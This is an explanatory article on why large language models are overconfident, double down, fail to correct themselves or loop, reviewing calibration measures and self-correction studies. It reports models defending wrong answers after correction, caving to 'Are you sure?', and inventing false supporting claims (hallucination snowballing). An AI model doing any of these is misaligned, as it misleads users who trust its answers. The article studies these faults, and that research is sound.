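# Overconfidence, doubling down and failed self-correction in large language models

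## How language models give answers, confidence and revisions

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Many of their answers are right, but a model can claim near certainty about a wrong answer, stand by it after a user corrects it, or miss its own mistakes when it reviews its work. Occasionally a model repeats the same few steps and never reaches an answer. Researchers have offered three main explanations, which differ over what a model can detect about its own answers and what its training rewards.

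### One token at a time

A model works in tokens, units of text that are each a word or part of one. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token it could add, picks one, puts it at the end of the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. For a question *x* and an answer *y* of *T* tokens, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write it as

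$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $y_1$ is the answer's first token, $y_2$ its second, and so on. Every factor after the first depends on the tokens already chosen.

An early error can spread because each new token depends on the text before it. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the model gives the right year a probability of 60% and a wrong year 40%. If the model samples the wrong year, that year appears in the text as a plain statement, with no sign that the model had given it the lower probability. The model may then be more likely to continue with reasons that fit the wrong year than with a retraction. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT and GPT-4 supported wrong answers with further false claims in this way, although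 they could identify 67% and 87% of their own mistakes, respectively, when asked about them separately.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured the effect in Qwen3, a family of open models. In the smallest model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model still made far fewer unsupported claims. Its rate after a supported claim was 29%, compared with 74% for the smallest model.

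A correlation of this kind could partly reflect hard topics, where any claim is likely to be wrong. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by inserting the errors themselves. Each turn, the model had to look up a word's number in a list and add it to a running total, and the researchers replaced a chosen share of its earlier totals with wrong ones. The more of these totals were wrong, the less accurate the model was at its hundredth turn, even if it was very large. This did not happen in Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on, so token-by-token generation allows errors to spread but does not make it inevitable.

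### Temperature

The model first gives each possible token a raw score. A formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, use the same formula to read a model's confidence in each answer option:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(x_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j/\tau)}$$

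Here $x_i$ is the score of option *i* and $\tau$ is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 73% and 27%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to 88% and 12%, and raising it to 2 changes them to 62% and 38%. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

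Developers usually recommend a temperature above zero. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, ran three open models at the recommended temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0. At such settings, a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if known, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. Greedy decoding makes the choice of token repeatable, but the answer can still be wrong.

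### Roles, chains of thought and kinds of model

In a chat, the model still receives a single run of text. Markers in the text, called conversational roles, label each passage as written by the user or the model, and the overall layout is called the chat template. The model therefore receives its earlier replies as input labeled as its own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models the same answers to multiple-choice questions, once as the model's reply and once as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answers were labeled as the model's, depending on how the researchers elicited it.

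A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Each step can use anything already in the text, which is why a chain of thought helps and also why errors spread. On the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 could not do even four additions in one go when it had to answer directly, while R1, the reasoning version, did over 100.

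How a model uses these formats depends on its training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose training stages are all public. Olmo 3 Base was first pretrained to predict the next token on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, then trained in two shorter stages on selected material. A base model mainly continues documents, but the selected material included some instructions and chains of thought to prepare this one for the next phase.

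That phase, post-training, turns the base model into one that answers users. Developers first fine-tune it on example replies, then on pairs of better and worse replies, and finally use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer and give the reward. In this way, *Olmo 3 Instruct*, the instruction-tuned model, learned to give short, direct replies, while *Olmo 3 Think* learned to write a long chain of thought before answering, which makes it a reasoning model. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the Instruct model also went through the first stage of reasoning training, because this improved its mathematics and code without making its replies longer.

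### Three measures of confidence

Token-probability confidence comes directly from the calculation that produces the answer. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher reads the probabilities of the letters A to D at the point where the answer goes, rescales them to add up to 1 and takes the largest as the model's confidence. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) did this for 23 open models in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*. Longer answers are harder to handle because their probability is a product that shrinks with every token. Researchers often take the *T*-th root of this product, where *T* is the number of tokens, to compare answers of different lengths. The same answer can also have several wordings, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", and the model's probability divides between them.

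Stated confidence is a figure or phrase that the model gives on request, such as "80%" or "fairly sure". It is the only one of the three measures that an ordinary user is likely to see. The model generates it token by token, like the rest of its text, and this process does not ensure that it matches the model's underlying probabilities.

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from the agreement among repeated samples, without access to its internals. They ask the same question *N* times at a temperature above zero and take the share of runs that give the most common answer. If seven runs out of ten give B, the confidence in B is 70%. This takes *N* times as much computing, and it fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten independent trials. The word has one D,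 so a wrong answer had a confidence of at least 50%.

A single answer can have a token probability of 62%, a stated confidence of 95% and an agreement of 70%. Such gaps are common. Across 30 models and 10 tasks, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the confidence a model states for an answer only weakly matches its internal confidence in that answer.

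### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be right. Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers and is separate from skill. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from its confidence which answers to trust.

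The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts *N* answers into *M* groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in group *m*, and acc and conf are the group's accuracy and average confidence.

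Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. It gets 45 of the first group right, which is 75%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. It gets 22 of the second group right, which is 55%, so the gap is 0.05. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

This model is overconfident in both groups, but the formula measures only the size of a gap, not its direction. If 26 of the 40 had been right, the second group would have been underconfident by 0.05 and the error would still have been 0.11. Showing overconfidence therefore also requires the signed difference. The result also depends on where the researcher sets the boundaries between groups.

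Researchers often report two other measures with it. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so it reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so halving them all would not change it.

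In the worked example, the Brier score is 0.226, where lower is better, and AUROC is about 0.61, counting ties as half. If the model instead gave all 100 answers a confidence of 67%, its overall accuracy, the calibration error would fall to zero and the Brier score would change only slightly, to 0.221, but AUROC would drop to 0.5, no better than chance. *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC alongside the other two scores for this reason.

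Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured token-probability confidence on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The base version of a small Qwen3 model had a calibration error of 0.04, and the instruction-tuned version in chat format had an error of 0.24. Across six models, calibration error rose by an average of 0.16, even though accuracy improved.

Studies disagree about which measure of confidence is best. On multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues found that token probabilities were best calibrated, followed by agreement among samples, hedging phrases and stated percentages. When they removed the answer options, hedging phrases (error 0.49) did better than token probabilities (0.54), but both did poorly. Earlier comparisons also conflict, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) attributes some of this to method, because the ranking can change with how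 researchers make the comparison, even when the answers are identical. A claim that a model "is overconfident" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

### Four behaviours that look alike

Overconfidence, doubling down, failed self-correction and reasoning loops can each occur alone, or several can occur in one conversation. Suppose a user asks how long a train journey takes if it starts at 9:40 and ends at 11:15. The right answer is 95 minutes.

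Overconfidence is confidence that is higher, on average, than the share of right answers. Suppose a model is asked how many minutes there are from 9:40 to 11:15, and it answers 85 with 99% confidence. One wrong answer cannot establish overconfidence, but if the model states 99% on a hundred such questions and gets 80 right, its confidence is 19 points too high. If the user points out that 9:40 to 10:40 is an hour and that 35 minutes remain, and the model immediately changes its answer to 95, it is responding to good evidence and not doubling down.

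Doubling down means keeping or defending a wrong answer after a challenge or contrary evidence. For example, a model answers "85 minutes" with 50% confidence when the correct answer is 95. The user shows the sum that gives 95, but the model insists on 85. The model doubled down even though its confidence was well calibrated, since half of its answers at that confidence level are right. The opposite fault is caving, where the model gives the correct answer of 95 and then abandons it because the user asks "Are you sure?"

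A model can fail to correct itself even when nobody challenges its answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, use the term intrinsic self-correction for revision without any information from outside the model, as opposed to revision with external feedback such as a test result. Suppose the model has again answered 85 with a well-calibrated confidence of 50%, and the user asks only for a second look. The model redoes the calculation and returns 85, failing to find its own error. When the user then supplies the correct calculation, the model accepts 95 rather than defending its earlier answer.

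A model can get stuck in a reasoning loop even after it has written the right answer. For example, it adds 60 and 35, gets 95, writes that it should check, and repeats the addition until it reaches its length limit, so the user never gets a reply. In this example, the model has made no arithmetic mistake, stated no confidence and faced no challenge to its answer.

There is some evidence that confidence does not reliably predict firmness, at least in certain models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares how reliably models solved problems in a clean conversation, across 50 attempts each, with how well they did after two wrong answers in their own earlier turns. For GPT-4.1 the correlation was only 0.13, so steady success on a problem was a poor guide to whether earlier errors would make the model fail. For Gemini-2.5-Pro it was 0.73.

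The three explanations differ on the cause. Huang and colleagues argue that models cannot properly judge whether their own reasoning is correct. According to *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models have this ability but often do not use it, and so leave errors in their own output that they had the knowledge to catch. Kalai and colleagues blame training and testing that reward a confident guess over "I don't know".

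## The view that models cannot judge their own answers

A model reviews its own answer using the same parameters that produced it. If those parameters encode a false date or a faulty method, the review will probably rely on it too. Huang and colleagues asked in 2023 why a model that can correct an answer does not give the correct one to begin with. On their account, a well-trained model with a clear prompt already gives about the best answer it can. A request to check adds words to the prompt but no evidence about the question, so it may make the answer worse as easily as better.

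*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) formalizes this argument. It assumes that the answer and every later critique share the same blind spots and are otherwise independent. Under that assumption, repeated self-critique can provide no more information about correctness than those blind spots allow. For example, a model with a wrong conversion factor for miles could approve the same wrong distance ten times, and the tenth approval would be no better evidence that the distance is right than the first.

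The way models check their work makes them more likely to repeat the original error. *S²R* (2025), which describes a method for training models to verify answers, reports that existing models tend to check a solution by solving the problem again, even when told not to. With Llama 3.1 8B as the base model, this kind of check accepted 87% of right answers on a set of math problems but caught only 67% of wrong ones.

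The argument has two gaps. If a wrong answer came from an unlucky sample, a second attempt can correct it. Some problems are also much easier to check than to solve, so a model could fail to solve one and still notice that its answer is wrong.

### The 2023 experiments

Huang and colleagues used three prompts in a row. The first asked for an answer, the second told the model to review that answer and find problems, and the third asked for an improved answer based on those problems. They ran up to two rounds of review on three datasets: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require several facts). GPT-3.5 answered the full sets of 1,319 GSM8K, 1,221 CommonSenseQA and 100 HotpotQA questions. The other models answered 200 questions from each of GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, and GPT-4 also answered the 100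 from HotpotQA.

| Model and dataset | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
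| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | not tested |
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | not tested |

The last column shows why earlier studies had reported large gains. Those studies used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model never had a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues reproduced the gains under this rule, but the gains vanished when the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

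Some of those gains required no understanding of the error. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a model that is told its answer is wrong and guesses at random among the untried options will, on average, fix half of its errors in two rounds. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

Asking a model to find problems in its answer implies that there are some, which might explain the losses. Huang and colleagues therefore tried neutral wording too, and the GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 rows come from a prompt saying that the answer could be correct or incorrect. When the prompt asked the model to verify its answer and explain, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell by only half a point, or one question in 200, and Llama-2's fell to 58.0% after one review instead of 43.5%. The size of the loss depended on the wording, but no prompt they tried improved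 accuracy.

They also questioned two other kinds of reported improvement. In one, several copies of a model debate an answer. With nine responses per question, debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote reached 88.2%. In the other, a model had to write text using a list of concepts, but the requirement to use all of them was clear only in the review prompt. When the researchers put this requirement in the first prompt, the first attempt covered 81.8% of the concepts, and self-correction lowered the figure to 75.1%.

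### When a revision helps

Suppose a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly. On review, it fixes a share *f* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *h* of its right ones. Wrong answers make up 1 − *a* of the total, so accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)f - ah$$

If *a* = 0.80, *f* = 0.20 and *h* = 0.06, the model first gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and 200 wrong. It then fixes 40 of the wrong answers and spoils 48 of the right ones, leaving 792 right. Accuracy falls by 0.8 percentage points, even though the model fixes wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

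Setting the change to zero gives the break-even ratio:

$$\frac{h}{f} = \frac{1-a}{a}$$

At 50% accuracy, *h* can equal *f* without lowering accuracy. At 80%, *h* can be at most a quarter of *f*, and at 95%, at most a nineteenth. A model that is 95% accurate and fixes 20% of its errors therefore loses accuracy if it spoils more than about 1% of its right answers. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that the same pair of rates can help a moderately accurate model and harm a very accurate one.

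Reitich applied this accounting to GPT-4's result on GSM8K, where 191 of 200 answers were right before the first review and 183 afterwards. Nine answers were wrong at the start, so the model corrected between zero and nine answers and changed between eight and 17 from right to wrong. Even if it had corrected all nine, its score would have fallen if it had changed more than nine of the 191 right answers (4.7%) to wrong ones.

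A model that ignored its first answer and sampled a new one in the same way would also break even on average, because it would spoil about as many right answers as it corrected wrong ones. A loss therefore means that the review did worse than asking again. This makes GPT-4's fall more damaging to the case for self-correction than it first appears, although eight questions are a small basis for a general claim. A gain means that the review helped, perhaps because the model recognized its error or just because it took more steps of reasoning.

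If the two rates stay constant, repeated reviews move accuracy toward *f*/(*f* + *h*), whatever the starting accuracy. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derived this limit and found that it matched results from five rounds of review across several models and datasets. With the rates in the example, the limit is 77%, so a model that starts at 80% slowly declines and one that starts at 60% improves.

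The rates may change from round to round in some methods. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models became worse at recognising right answers as those answers went through more rounds of correction, though the method still corrected more answers than it made wrong.

### Newer tests of self-correction

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, introduced CorrectBench, which compares correction methods on seven datasets covering everyday knowledge, science, mathematics and code. They used about 100 questions from each dataset and averaged the results over several models. RCI, the method that most of Huang's prompts came from, lowered accuracy on four of the datasets. Across all seven, the changes ranged from −5.3 to +5.9 points.

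Other methods did much better. In Chain-of-Verification, a model writes questions that test its answer, answers them and then revises. The method raised accuracy on six of the seven datasets, including by 4.2 points on MATH (competition problems) and 18.9 points on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). But Reflexion without its usual outside tools lowered accuracy by 18.8 points on GSM8K. The effect therefore depended heavily on the method, although the main results have no error bars.

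The large gain on GPQA is hard to interpret because the starting accuracy was only 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing on the test's usual four-option form. The first answers may have suffered from poor prompts or formatting, which a second attempt could fix without finding an error in reasoning. On GSM8K, a single prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning reached 92.0%, almost the same as Chain-of-Verification's 92.2%. This supports Huang's complaint that some apparent self-correction makes up for a weak first prompt.

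Tie and colleagues also measured the two rates directly. Using Chain-of-Verification, Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and changed 7.5% of right ones to wrong. At these rates, a review raises accuracy if it starts below about 84% and lowers it if it starts higher. But the answers came from several different models, so the test partly measured how well Claude could correct other models' work. It could fix many of their errors just by solving the problems itself.

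In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tested whether models can recognize an error separately from whether they can fix it. Three models each answered 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. For each wrong answer, Li asked the model whether it was correct, asked for a revision, and separately asked for a revision using the model's own hint about where the error was.

| Model | Wrong answers | Recognised as wrong | Fixed without a hint | Fixed with a hint |
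|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |

Claude 3 Haiku fixed almost three times as many errors as it recognised, probably because a request to revise led it to solve the problem again. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its errors but fixed only about a quarter. Neither result fits a simple account in which a model finds a mistake and then corrects it. GPT-3.5's recognition rate is also weaker evidence of judgement than it looks, because Li tested only wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would score 100%.

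Li concludes that stronger models correct a smaller share of their errors because the errors they still make are deeper, such as a misreading of the problem rather than a slip in arithmetic. This is plausible, but DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors and fixed five, so the 95% confidence interval for its correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models. The models also classified their own errors, which requires some of the ability being tested. Li also claims that hints hurt every model, but in the paper's table DeepSeek-Chat fixed eight errors with a hint and five without.

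### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

Solving a satisfiability (SAT) problem means setting variables to true or false so that every clause in a logical formula holds. Finding such a setting can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. If models fail to correct themselves mainly because checking is as hard as solving, they should be much better at correcting their answers to SAT problems.

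*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found that having five models review their answers once eliminated about 66% of their SAT errors on average. It also tested them on BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The shares of answers that two of the models corrected or made wrong, based on the paper's counts of changed answers, are shown here.

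| Task and model | Before | After | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 68% | 0.5% |
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 73% | 0% |
| BBEH multiple choice, DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.0% | 42.8% | 11% | 8% |
| BBEH multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5% | 20.0% | 17% | 63% |
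| Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |

The SAT results are strong evidence against the claim that models can never judge their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed nearly three quarters of its errors and made none of its right answers wrong, which repeated guessing could not achieve. Part of the improvement may come from the prompt, because only the review prompt included an instruction to check the clauses one by one.

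When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its answers on Humanity's Last Exam, it lost 77% of its right answers, but its accuracy still rose because it had so few right answers to lose. This result is close to what fresh guesses would produce, and the rise was not statistically significant. A higher score after a review is therefore not enough to show that a model could identify which answers to change.

Gains from review also varied across the 23 tasks in BBEH. Two other language models rated how easy each task was to check, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the average gain. Accuracy rose by 16.2 points on logic puzzles about who lives in which house and fell by 4.3 points on movie recommendations. In the word game Codenames, where a clue has no single right answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue 98.7% of the time, and its score dropped.

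The earlier survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) reached a similar conclusion. It reports that no previous study had shown successful self-correction through prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to it, such as those with answers that a model can break into parts.

### Longer reasoning can lose a right answer

Reasoning models revise their work as they write their chain of thought, without being asked. More reasoning usually helps, but not always. In Anthropic's published results, Claude Opus 4.8 had a lower pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, at the maximum reasoning setting than at the setting below it. On FrontierCode, another coding test, both Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 were also less accurate at the maximum setting than at the one below. These averages do not show whether the models found correct solutions and then abandoned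 them.

In one experiment, Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, answered 1,198 multiple-choice questions, and the experimenters recorded which answer it favoured at several points in its chain of thought. On 179 questions, or 15%, it favoured the right answer at some point but finished with a wrong one.

Some of these could have been lucky guesses on hard questions. But when the experimenters reran the questions, the model reached and lost the right answer again in 47% of cases. In about a quarter, it had given the right answer a probability above 90% before abandoning it, which is hard to explain as a guess.

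### Do the 2023 results still apply?

Critics of the 2023 conclusion can point out that GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 had little or no training in how to revise, unlike newer reasoning models. Tie and colleagues saw little change in DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model, and Stav and colleagues measured gains of only one or two points for Gemini 3 Pro on BBEH. A small gain from an extra review is weak evidence that a reasoning model cannot correct itself, because if the model has already checked its work, there are fewer errors left to correct.

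Not all newer models benefit, though. In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), Liu and Meng tested repeated self-correction on mathematics and everyday reasoning. Accuracy rose by 3.4 percentage points for o3-mini and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, stayed level for o4-mini, and fell for GPT-5. The models that did not lose accuracy changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones. This fits the break-even formula, which implies that very accurate models can make almost no such changes without losing accuracy.

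The prompt still made a large difference. GPT-4o-mini lost 6.2 points under the ordinary prompt, but gained 0.2 when Liu and Meng told it to verify its answer before changing anything. The share of correct answers it changed to wrong ones fell from 2% to zero. Most of the loss had come from unnecessary revision, and preventing it did not make the model noticeably better at fixing errors. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) also reports that some methods that revise frequently are less accurate than methods that revise selectively, so training has to teach a model when to keep its answer.

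These results support a narrower claim than the title of Huang's paper. Models often judge their answers poorly when checking requires the same knowledge or reasoning as solving, and a badly worded review can leave the answers worse than no review would. Even in those cases, a model that fails to correct an answer may still have the knowledge to do so, since some models correct an error when it appears in a user's message but not when it appears in their own.

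## The view that models can correct themselves but often do not

When a model fails to correct an error, a user can't tell whether it lacks the necessary knowledge or has it but doesn't use it, because the wrong answer stays in both cases. Researchers distinguish the two cases by showing the model the same error in another setting. If the model rejects the error there, a different prompt or more training might fix the problem without adding knowledge.

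### Hallucination snowballing

Zhang and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given university, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. All the numbers were prime, and none of the senators or routes existed, so a wrong answer would come with a specific false claim that the researchers could check. For instance, GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9,677. The product is 9,685, and in a new session GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

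ChatGPT answered 39.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 16.6%, yet they rejected most of their own false claims in separate sessions. Zhang and colleagues attributed the errors to answering before reasoning. Both models opened with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time and then wrote an explanation to fit. When the prompt told them to think step by step first, the error rate fell to zero on the senator questions and to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a false claim that it could reject in a separate session.

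The separate question was much easier than the original one, since testing whether 13 divides a number takes one division and testing whether the number is prime takes many. The researchers had also already picked out the false claim. Every claim they tested was false, so a model that tended to answer "no" would have scored well. The experiment therefore shows that the models could often reject a false claim that someone else had singled out, but not that they could find it unaided.

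Chakrabarti looked for warning signs as models wrote. In Qwen3 models, uncertainty about the next token jumped at the first unsupported claim but halved within one token. Semantic entropy, a measure of how much repeated samples differ in meaning, was about 30% lower for the false claims that followed than for the first one. A monitor that relies only on the model's uncertainty is therefore most likely to catch the first false claim and may miss those built on it. Chakrabarti reduced later unsupported claims by 35% to 74% by adjusting how the model chose tokens, but the method needed a second, usually stronger, model for comparison.

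### The same error in two places

Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* makes a more controlled comparison. In one condition, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as "1 + 1 = 3". In the other, the user's message contains only the question, and the researcher writes the same wrong answer at the start of the model's reply. The model then continues from that point without being asked to check anything. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the reply reaches the right answer.

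The benchmark has three datasets. SCLI5 contains 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, each paired with an obviously wrong answer. GSM8K-SC contains 1,313 solutions to school mathematics problems, each with one mistake inserted by GPT-4.1. PRM800K-SC contains 448 mathematics solutions with real mistakes made by earlier language models.

Tsui tested 14 open models without a reasoning mode, or with it switched off, at a temperature of zero. If $A_{\text{user}}$ is the share of errors that a model corrects in the user's message and $A_{\text{own}}$ the share that it corrects in its own reply, the self-correction blind spot is

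$$\text{Blind spot} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

For example, a model that corrects 80% of errors in the user's message and 28.4% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 1 − 28.4/80 = 64.5%. Tsui measured the same average blind spot across the 14 models. The table shows the average share of errors corrected in each position and the result of adding "Wait" after an error in the model's reply.

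| Dataset | In the user's message | In the model's reply | In the model's reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Models differed widely even on the trivial questions. Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%. The blind spot also appeared at a higher temperature, in logic and object-tracking tasks, and in commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own reply, and its average blind spot was 41.4%.

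The blind spot is a ratio, so it can be large even when lack of knowledge explains most failures. On PRM800K-SC, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 18.1% of errors in the user's message and 2.0% in its own reply, a blind spot of 89%. But it also failed to correct about 82% of the errors in the user's message.

A second problem is that the two conditions differ in the error's position in the conversation as well as its role label. When the error is in the user's message, the model has to write a new turn right after it. When the error is in the model's own reply, it may come at the end of what looks like a finished answer, so the model can stop there, as it does after "The answer is 3" in Tsui's own example. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effects of role and position. The result therefore shows that models rarely reopen an answer without a request, whereas Huang and colleagues had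 asked for a review and still found no gain.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that models were more likely to identify an error in their own claim when it was presented as someone else's. Telling a model to distrust itself, or repeating the claim within its own text, helped less, which makes it less likely that extra attention to the claim explains the improvement. Most of the improvement came in standard instruction-tuned models, because some others already identified nearly all the errors. The 30 cases per setting were too few to show much about which kinds of claims benefit most. The method also requires someone to locate the wrong claim first.

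### Training data as a cause

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples used in fine-tuning. People who write or rate example replies tend to prefer polished answers, so a model sees few replies that make a mistake and then correct it. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait", "but" and "however". The median example contained none in each of five ordinary fine-tuning datasets, compared with 30 and 170 in two datasets written by reasoning models. Some of this difference probably comes from length, since reasoning models write much longer texts and "but" has many uses besides correction.

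To test the explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 chains of thought from a dataset with many corrections. This reduced its average blind spot by 76.0%.

| Dataset | User's errors corrected, before | User's errors corrected, after | Own-reply errors corrected, before | Own-reply errors corrected, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 79.7% | 67.8% | 13.6% | 61.9% |
| GSM8K-SC | 65.2% | 55.6% | 1.9% | 36.3% |
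| PRM800K-SC | 18.1% | 29.5% | 2.0% | 23.2% |

On two datasets, the model became worse at correcting the user's errors, which would lower the blind spot even if self-correction had not improved. But its gains in correcting its own errors were far larger than these losses. Although two of the three tests were about mathematics, less than 2% of the training examples were, so the model seems to have learned a habit of correction rather than new mathematics.

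The experiment shows that training of this kind can reduce the blind spot. It is weaker evidence that a lack of corrections caused the blind spot, because the new examples also taught the model to reason at greater length. Models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 600,000 reasoning examples had blind spots 84.1% smaller on average than the comparable Llama models. The larger model, with 70 billion parameters, corrected 91.6% of GSM8K-SC errors in its own reply and 88.9% in the user's message. The smaller model still had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions.

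### The effect of "Wait"

Several reasoning models often begin with "Wait" when they continue from an error. Tsui added this word after the error in the output of models without reasoning training, which reduced their average blind spot by 89.3% without changing the models. The share of errors that DeepSeek-V3 corrected rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, close to the 90.8% of its reasoning counterpart, R1. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 4.5% to 79.3%, compared with 89.4% in its reasoning mode. The word contains no information about the right answer, so the models must already have had the knowledge needed for these corrections.

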